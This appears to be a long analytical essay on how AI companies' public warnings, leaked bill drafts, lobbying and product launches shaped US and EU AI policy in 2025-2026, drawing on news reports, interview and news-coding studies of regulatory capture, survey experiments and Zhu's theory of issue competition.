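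But Sacks was right that the companies could do some things alone. Anthropic needed no one's permission to commit to outside evaluators, and OpenAI shelved a version of Astra later that month. His challenge is also a reasonable test of sincerity, because a company that only asks for limits on everyone has not yet given anything up.

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, raised a different objection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were pushing companies into a race to the bottom, but disputed who should be in charge of stopping it. He objected that Amodei was proposing to set the pace of a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but still thought that the industry should not police itself.

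Anthropic's share prospectus, which leaked at the end of September, warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Such a warning could put investors off, so it may be some evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. But lawyers fill prospectuses with every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over the ones left out.

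### OpenAI's open window

Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. "Policy window" is Kingdon's term for the moment when action becomes possible. Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting and stronger security, applied only to the few companies building the most capable systems. He said OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards in the meantime.

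Lehane endorsed four California bills:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence |
| SB 1119 | Protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Make companies that supply synthetic genes screen orders under federal standards |

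He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and was supporting them "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". Companies seldom say publicly that they have changed their position on a bill, and outsiders can check OpenAI's reason against its other disclosures that summer.

The endorsement is less impressive because it came after all four bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom. It was too late to affect the legislature's votes, but it could still have influenced whether he signed them. OpenAI had already written to him in August about SB 1119, which became law the day after the endorsement. Lehane also called for federal legislation but did not name a bill that OpenAI would support, saying only that the company expected to back something that "materially raises the safety bar".

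Curi and Fried (2026), in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley*, reported that lawmakers in both parties were increasingly frustrated with companies that welcomed regulation in principle but were unhelpful about the details. Representative Ro Khanna said he had lost trust in OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and after the company backed out of testifying at a hearing. "They've been playing games," he said. A senior Democratic aide thought better of OpenAI's staff, saying they were always reachable by phone and honest about disagreements, but found the whole industry slow and indecisive. Lehane replied that OpenAI had taken part constructively in dozens of meetings.

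### The Senate talks

Neither appeal could have prompted the bipartisan safety bill, which senators were already negotiating. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. By the next morning, they were again arguing over how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Amodei's essay came out on 12 September, after both the talks and this disagreement had begun.

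The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

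Chief executives agreed that something must be done, but their agreement was of little help with these choices. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and feared that the result would let the industry police itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose public statements sounded most alike, were therefore on different sides of the most promising bill in Congress.

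Republican leaders mostly agreed with Sacks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could slow down without Congress, and proposed a summit. Trump blamed "a lot of negative forces" for bringing up things that wouldn't happen. The clearest sign that the essay influenced any politician came from Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. More statements like his, especially from sitting lawmakers, would be stronger evidence of the essay's influence.

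By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, six companies signed the voluntary safety accord at the White House. The one-page document called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, who had asked the companies to do roughly this, declared that they were "accepting responsibility".

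The accord did take up an idea close to the first step in Amodei's plan. Outside evaluation was already in several bills by then, however, so his essay was probably one influence among several. (Trump also ordered officials that day to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", a reminder that companies are not the only ones who can choose the words of the debate.)

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its publication gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what a company's leader said in public with what the company's staff asked for in private.

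Stanciuc (2026) describes the leaked bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

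Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version weaker in two main ways. It had no standards or licences for model evaluators, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. It also made models very hard to block. The court would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users from blocking a model, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

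| Subject | What Amodei said in public | What the leaked draft contained |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking dangerous models | Government should be able to do it | Commerce must win a court case, under narrow conditions |
| Outside evaluators | They should work inside companies, with access like an employee's | They must report imminent risks within 72 hours, but can certify themselves |
| The pace of development | Companies must slow down, with limits on unchecked progress | Left for later proposals |

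The draft also overrode state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though it left child safety and civil rights laws in place. The July version of FRONTIER did much the same. But Anthropic's text gave the Commerce Department no power to set or raise standards later, so with those state laws overridden, only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim considered this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year.

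Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, offered some defence of the draft. He explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's existing framework in legislative language, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length but is not persuaded, arguing that a company's draft becomes the starting point for bargaining, so a weak one signals that the company would accept something weaker. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to rewrite it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as being on the defensive.

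Hashim argues that the Trump administration had treated Anthropic capriciously and that the company wrote the draft to protect itself. The draft's details fit this explanation well. It would let only one department suspend a model, and only with a judge's approval, which would have prevented the June directive against Fable 5. Amodei's warnings may still have been sincere, since a company can fear both its own technology and its own government, even if the bill it writes is mostly about the government.

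Critics said OpenAI's industrial policy paper asked for more than the company expected to get. Anthropic's draft fell short of what its chief executive had said was necessary. In both cases, only a leak revealed that the public statement was a poor guide to what the company would work for in Congress.

### Congress after the election

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The party's proposals were growing more ambitious even before the election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing frontier AI, covering catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)).

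In late November, senators reacted to a warning that the companies themselves had not issued. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that employees increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be safely released. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that four senators demanded action within about a day. "The people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm," wrote Mark Kelly, who wanted independent examiners in the companies immediately. Brian Schatz called waiting until next year indefensible, and Bernie Sanders wanted to halt advanced development.

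These leaks may be more persuasive than an essay by a chief executive, because the people talking risk their jobs and have no share price to protect. But such leaks are harder to check. The senators could not know how many of the companies' thousands of employees shared the two dozen sources' fear.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. The outline went well beyond the leaked draft, so the backlash may have had some effect, though Anthropic had said in October that it was still working out how to turn the pacing ideas into policy. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as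 Democrats eye oversight*, linked the essay's timing to the coming change of control in Congress.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. On both points they differ greatly from what Anthropic had circulated two months earlier.

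The companies' warnings probably helped make such bills respectable. But the summer's break-ins happened independently of any essays about them, and the election changed which bills had a chance. FRONTIER dates from July, before the essays by Amodei and Lehane. The September statements are better evidence that the companies influenced how far legislators were willing to go than that they influenced whether legislators took up the subject.

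### The lawsuits

Company leaders' statements also became an issue in two lawsuits with opposing aims. In one, filed on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

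On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen sued five developers for not slowing development enough. They asked a San Francisco court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit cites the leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

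The allegations in both suits are unproven. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. The non-profits have quotations that better support their case, but they ask for a remedy that a judge may think is for Congress to decide. Whatever the courts decide, the suits give company lawyers a reason to advise their executives to say less. That would be a loss if the warnings are accurate, because the public has few other ways to learn what a developer thinks of a model it hasn't released.

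### Survey experiments on AI warnings

Unlike case histories, experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of everything else that happened in the same month, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made that complaint about the pause letter. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present problems such as discrimination and disinformation, or about AI's benefits.

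The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried considerably more about immediate harms than about extinction. So the simple version of the distraction argument, that fear of one risk reduces fear of another, looks wrong.

The argument may still hold for governments, because a Senate committee has limited staff and hearing days. When Congress spent the autumn of 2026 on rogue agents, it had less time for biased hiring software, even if voters cared about both. An experiment on individual readers doesn't test for this effect in governments, and neither it nor the Ipsos polls show which issue people put first.

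Hoes and Gilardi varied the message and not the speaker, so their results don't show whether a warning from Altman persuades people more than the same warning from a scientist or an official. In a classic study of speakers, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and changed only the supposed source. They attributed one article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all the articles, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they didn't.

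Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students seem to have remembered the argument but stopped connecting it with its source. Later research found that this happens only under certain conditions, but the original result suggests that suspicion of a company's motives may protect people from its message for less time than one would expect. It is also unclear how the public would classify an AI executive, who knows the technology as well as Oppenheimer knew physics but has far more money at stake.

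Politicians may respond differently from the public. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), a field experiment in which an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators. Legislators engaged with a story about AI roughly as much as with expert information. This helps company leaders, who can offer plenty of both. But engaging with an email takes only a few seconds, and the sender was a think tank. Legislators have more reason to distrust a developer asking for rules that its rivals would also have to follow.

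This evidence is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect outside an experiment. Participants read a few headlines once and then answer questions while the headlines are fresh. A real campaign lasts for months, and people also hear rebuttals from figures like Sacks. Repetition could make the effect larger, or the rebuttals could make it smaller. Participants have usually read about AI already, so an experiment measures the effect of one more warning on people who have had many.

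Greater public worry about AI does not produce a law by itself. In September 2026, the Senate talks stalled even though the heads of several leading developers were publicly asking for a slower pace and voters were uneasy about AI. Basu expected that any meaningful regulation would still have to survive Trump's veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

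## Interview and news-coding studies of industry influence

David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fearmongering. His accusation fits the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of capture, which holds that established companies may welcome strict rules because new competitors find them harder to meet. OpenAI's critics in Brussels worried instead that a company would persuade officials to adopt rules too weak to protect the public.

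Under the definition in Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

Agenda-setting can lead to capture, but identifying capture also requires a judgment about whom a policy serves. Supporters and opponents of the June 2026 order on reviewing models could agree that Anthropic helped put hacking on the White House's agenda. To decide whether the order is an example of capture, they would also have to agree on whom it serves, which is hard for AI because regulation has many possible goals. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but experts also mentioned innovation, competitiveness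 and legal certainty, and a law that serves one goal may sacrifice another.

### Interviews with AI policy experts

Wei and his co-authors held the interviews in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They found experts through their employers, published lists, web searches and referrals from people they knew, and sought a range of backgrounds and political views. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, five were researchers, six worked for American think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation, and four worked for similar organisations in the EU and Britain. One interview was with a group, so the total number of people was slightly higher. The team did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

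| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a narrative, a standard or a way to measure harm |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about a model, or publicising only flattering ones |
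| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to engineers and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events |

The study uses the term "agenda-setting" broadly. Interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. They also described company workshops that steered officials towards particular risks. One AI ethics researcher thought the heavy focus on text and image generators meant that police, military and surveillance uses of AI were ignored.

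Companies also influenced policy by setting default standards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own conduct, and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House gave legislators a ready model of what regulation might look like. One think-tank executive said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Companies can also choose the metrics. The ethics researcher complained that they treated demographic diversity in generated pictures as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, although it was only a very small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else in the room.

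Much of this is framing, and a default standard may affect the content of a rule more than whether officials take up the subject. The count of 15 is therefore not a count of interviews that produced evidence of agenda-setting in the narrower sense of getting an issue noticed. Wei and his co-authors also note that such influence isn't always harmful, since companies sometimes regulate themselves well.

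The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant. This made the answers easier to compare, but it may have prompted experts to mention channels they wouldn't have thought of on their own. The number of interviews that mention a channel shows how many experts considered it important, not how many laws it changed. None of the experts worked for a developer at the time, so none could describe a developer's strategy as a current employee, although the congressional staff had experienced developers' efforts to influence them.

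Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that future rules would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. One of the three thought that AI companies weren't yet seeking this advantage because they had not commercialised their products. This was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer holds for companies with large revenues.

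Wei and his co-authors did not list product launches as a channel. The closest they came was the remark about text and image generators, and a complaint that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The interviewers did not ask how much of the interest in AI came from ChatGPT and how much from lobbying, and anyone in Washington would have had trouble saying little more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

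The study proposes that governments build up their own technical expertise, for example by fully funding NIST, the US standards agency, so that officials depend less on companies' explanations. It also recommends independent funding for academics and auditors, stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry, and more access for civil society before anyone drafts a law. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure rules alone would do much to curb industry's influence. Many thought no targeted measure could stop officials from deferring to people they admire.

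### Coding the news for patterns of capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate influence, including lobbying, political donations, hyping technology, funding research and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs. They drew the list partly from research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and partly from news stories that seven experts discussed at weekly meetings over ten months.

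The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum, and used them to check that the list of patterns worked. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around four events: the British AI summit and the AI Act negotiations in late 2023 and early 2024, the Korean summit in 2024, and the Paris summit in early 2025. A search for AI policy news in those periods returned 24,629 results. The team kept only the Reuters stories, filtered their headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" and "regulation", discarded irrelevant ones by hand, and sampled from the 181 that remained.

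They found 249 instances of the patterns, and at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. Just under half of the articles also contained a narrative that justified the influence. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12).

The two sets of articles gave very different results:

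| Share of articles containing | Researchers' forum (25) | Reuters (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

The researchers chose the forum articles because they concerned regulation and capture, so the higher figures there are to be expected, and a combined total is a poor measure of how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure of three per cent is surely too low, because lobbyists mostly work in private and a news agency can report only what it learns of.

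Two people coded each article separately. They recorded exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any pattern they could not agree on. Discussion fixes careless mistakes, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team with the same instructions might well have recorded quite different patterns.

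The definition of capture is also loose. Some of the most frequent patterns involved companies disregarding laws on copyright, privacy, labour or competition, or interpreting them in their own favour. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily influenced any official. Under the interview study's two-part test, most of the 249 instances are attempts at influence whose results nobody checked.

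Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show any effect on regulation. The University of Edinburgh, one of the universities involved, gave its summary a more confident title, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, but the summary also says that the team can't establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

The news study can't isolate the effect of launches either. Of its 27 patterns, "Hyping technologies" comes closest to covering them, but it includes any exaggerated claim, whether or not the claim is about a product. The team also chose its periods around summits and negotiations. The average number of patterns per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that January, but Trump also took office that month and France held its AI summit in February,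 so any of these events could have caused the rise.

### Comparing companies' requests with policy texts

To find out whether companies got what they wanted, researchers can compare what companies asked for with what governments then published. Experts' impressions and news reports don't show this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a convenient case because the White House had invited comments and published all 10,068 of them.

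Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed the comments before the plan came out. Technology companies mostly wanted light regulation and American leadership, while civil society groups put more weight on safety, civil liberties and copyright. Among the companies, older business suppliers tended to argue for responsible AI, frontier developers and internet platforms tended to argue for speed, and Anthropic was unusual in arguing for safety. Almost any plan would therefore have pleased some part of the industry.

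IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals, compared the finished plan with comments from 755 organisations. The administration adopted popular requests for AI education, data centres and energy. It also gave high priority to fighting "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Georgetown University student Rishi Dinesh, compared the plan more closely with the comments of seven large companies.

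| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt data centres from some environmental reviews | OpenAI | Adopted it |
| Create a nationwide permit for data centres | Meta | Promised to explore one |
| Support open models | Meta | Adopted it |
| Override state AI laws | Amazon, Google, OpenAI | Threatened some states' funding instead |
| Loosen controls on chip exports | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Called for stricter enforcement |
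| Federal privacy law; safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Left them out |

The permitting requests are the comparison's best evidence of influence. OpenAI and Meta named particular legal instruments that also appear in the plan. Officials could have thought of them independently, or heard of them from builders and energy companies, but a shared enthusiasm for data centres would not produce so close a match.

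The evidence on open models is much weaker. Dinesh thinks Meta probably influenced that part of the plan because no other company in his sample discussed the subject. But DeepSeek had released R1 less than two months before comments closed, which gave officials a strong reason of their own to want American open models. Either Meta's comment or DeepSeek's launch could explain the sentence in the plan, so the text can't show which mattered more.

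Dinesh also argues that the similarities are no coincidence because the law requires agencies to consider public comments. That duty applies to binding rules, but the plan was only advisory, and an official can consider a comment without acting on it. The companies' defeat on export controls was less complete than the plan suggests, because the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the Biden-era rule they most disliked.

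The plan reflected ordinary citizens' concerns less closely. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright, which the plan does not mention. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of public consultations on AI in three countries, likewise argues that policymakers aren't really listening to citizens' concerns. But the omission also disappointed organisations that wanted the government to endorse a broad right to train models on other people's work, so it isn't proof that officials deferred to companies.

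Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared lobbying papers with the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025, article by article. Two trade associations wanted to end a duty to register AI systems that companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed deleting that duty. Industry groups also wanted to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least a year after technical standards were ready, and the Commission proposed a delay of almost a year and a half. Meta asked for a pause of the whole Act but did not get one.

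That comparison covers only the proposals. Legislators kept the delay in the final law but set fixed dates, and they added the ban on nudification tools. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, concludes that the agreed text weakens the AI Act and emboldens industry lobbying. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that many people already thought the original August 2026 deadline unrealistic. The EU might therefore have postponed the high-risk duties even with much less lobbying, though companies were delighted with the delay.

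Another fear is that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 comments submitted to 40 US federal consultations about AI, using a language model to extract each comment's cited sources. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

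Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information, but their "business" category covers far more than AI developers. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave legal citations to them. A company whose chief executive can meet the commerce secretary also has less need to support its written comments with references.

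The study did not measure whether comments changed policy, but Tran's team describes earlier research by Love on 854 federal rules. Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups while rejecting them, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

### Lobbying, election money and the timing of launches

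AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Frontier developers that sell little besides AI account for a small but fast-growing part of such spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years (Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times).

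The larger companies' lobbying totals also cover subjects such as tax and privacy. Dinesh found that only about a fifth of the bills that eight large AI companies reported lobbying on in 2024 had AI or a related term in the title. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

Election spending is larger and harder to add up. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Birhane and colleagues report that the super PAC had pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. By May 2026, Bloomberg Law put the money in the wider fight over AI rules at hundreds of millions of dollars. Elon Musk's $250 million for pro-Trump groups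 in 2024 would exceed most of these sums, but he had many political aims besides AI.

All this spending makes it difficult to isolate what a launch did, because companies were spending heavily in the same months as their most important releases:

| Quarter of 2026 | Some of the reported federal lobbying | Events in the same months |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $20 million by 11 technology companies and their trade associations | The controversy over Grok's images |
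| April–June | $3.17 million by OpenAI and Anthropic, a record for the pair | Claude Mythos Preview; the June order; Fable 5 |
| July–September | $5.9 million by Meta, the most of any Big Tech company | GPT-5.6; Kimi K3; the Hugging Face break-in; the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The rows cover different companies, so they don't form a trend. The first figure comes from Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026), the second from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and the third from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

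Companies report their lobbying quarterly, so a launch at the start of April and a meeting at the end of June fall in the same period, and the totals don't show which came first. Even exact dates would not solve the problem, because a launch can cause lobbying. Wei and his co-authors cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Some of those lobbyists presumably had work only because ChatGPT had made Congress interested.

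Lobbying makes a launch's effect on policy hard to measure. Researchers who ignore lobbying will attribute its results to the launch, but if they compare only months with equal lobbying, they will miss the influence the launch had by prompting more lobbying. A company may also time its lobbying to take advantage of a release it has planned for months. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, links a jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation, which suggests that companies were at least partly reacting to existing attention.

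DeepSeek's R1 comes closest to a launch without lobbying, since DeepSeek took little part in the American policy debate. But OpenAI wrote to the White House about R1 within two months, which makes the effect of the release hard to separate from the effect of a competitor's lobbying.

### The fight over state laws

Even wealthy companies can fail to get the policies they want, and the clearest example is their attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. In 2025, Google and OpenAI asked for a federal law that would override state rules, and Amazon also complained of a "patchwork" of state laws. The White House supported a moratorium on state AI laws in that summer's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

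The administration then tried other methods. In the Action Plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on some federal funding, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Birhane and colleagues call that order a ban, but only Congress can override state laws, as TechTarget explained during the debate over the Action Plan. States passed more than 100 further AI laws in the first half of 2026. Companies tried again in Congress that autumn, when both the Senate draft and Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws. But by early December, none of the three serious federal bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

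These defeats are strong evidence that the industry doesn't simply get the laws it wants. They are weaker evidence against the kind of capture Wei's interviewees feared, because many of them were worried about having no regulation at all, and Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law. Federal pressure may also have steered the states away from frontier safety and towards companion chatbots and data centres. But voters had their own reasons to care about their children and their electricity bills, so it is hard to say how many frontier safety bills the threat of a federal challenge kept off state agendas.

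## Whether a company's influence on the agenda is a public good

Economists use "public good" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means anything that benefits the public. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains, economists require the good to be non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anybody else, and non-excludable, meaning that its supplier can't keep people from using it. A grain of rice is rival because two people can't both eat it. A streetlight is a public good because it shines on all the neighbours at once, whether or not they helped to pay for it.

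### Knowledge and attention

Once it is published, knowledge of what a model can do is a public good, because no one can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that AI could find serious flaws in every major operating system, a bank in Brazil and a hospital in Norway could both act on the information. Economists would call paid access to a model, such as a chatbot subscription, a club good, because many people can share the service but the company can shut out anyone who doesn't pay.

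A public good in this sense can still do harm. Criminals can use the knowledge as easily as banks can, and rival developers who learn what is possible may hurry to match it.

Markets also tend to supply too little of such goods, because people can benefit without paying. A developer that ran expensive tests and published the results would bear the whole cost, while its competitors and every government shared the benefit. A launch partly solves this problem, since the product brings in money and the public learns about AI as a side effect. But it gives developers more reason to produce knowledge that helps sell the product. OpenAI had an obvious reason to show in 2022 that ChatGPT could write, and much less reason to find out how many users talked to it about suicide.

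Attention fails the first test, since a Senate committee has only so many hearing days. Media attention is closer to what economists call a common-pool resource, such as a stock of fish. Anyone may try to catch some, but each catch leaves less for others. (Committee time is less open to all, because the chair decides whom to invite.)

### Zhu's zero-sum theory

Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that public concern about one issue rises at the expense of concern about others. The main American television newscasts had room for 12 to 15 stories a night. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

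With only two issues, Zhu's model comes down to one equation:

Δ*P* = *b*(*M* × *Q*) − *c*(*N* × *P*)

*P* is the share of people most concerned about the first issue, and *Q* is the share most concerned about its rival. *M* and *N* are the amounts of news about each issue in the previous period. The first term represents people who switch from the rival to the first issue because of news about the first issue, and the second represents people who switch the other way. The constants *b* and *c* measure how strongly people respond to news.

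In an invented example, 5% of people care most about AI and 30% care most about prices. Each subject gets ten news stories in a week, and both constants are 0.01. AI gains 3 percentage points from prices and loses half a point to prices, for a net rise of 2.5 points. An issue that few people yet care about has a lot to gain from coverage and little to lose, which was roughly AI's position when ChatGPT came out.

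Zhu tested the theory on the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. He compared polls on the country's most important problem with stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three television networks. The deficit and the war did draw public concern away from each other. But news about either one made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the effects on the economy.

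Zhu counted four of the six relationships among the issues as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The three issues accounted for only 40% of the poll answers, so he couldn't see what happened to the public's other concerns. He acknowledged exceptions to the rule, citing research in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases did not compete.

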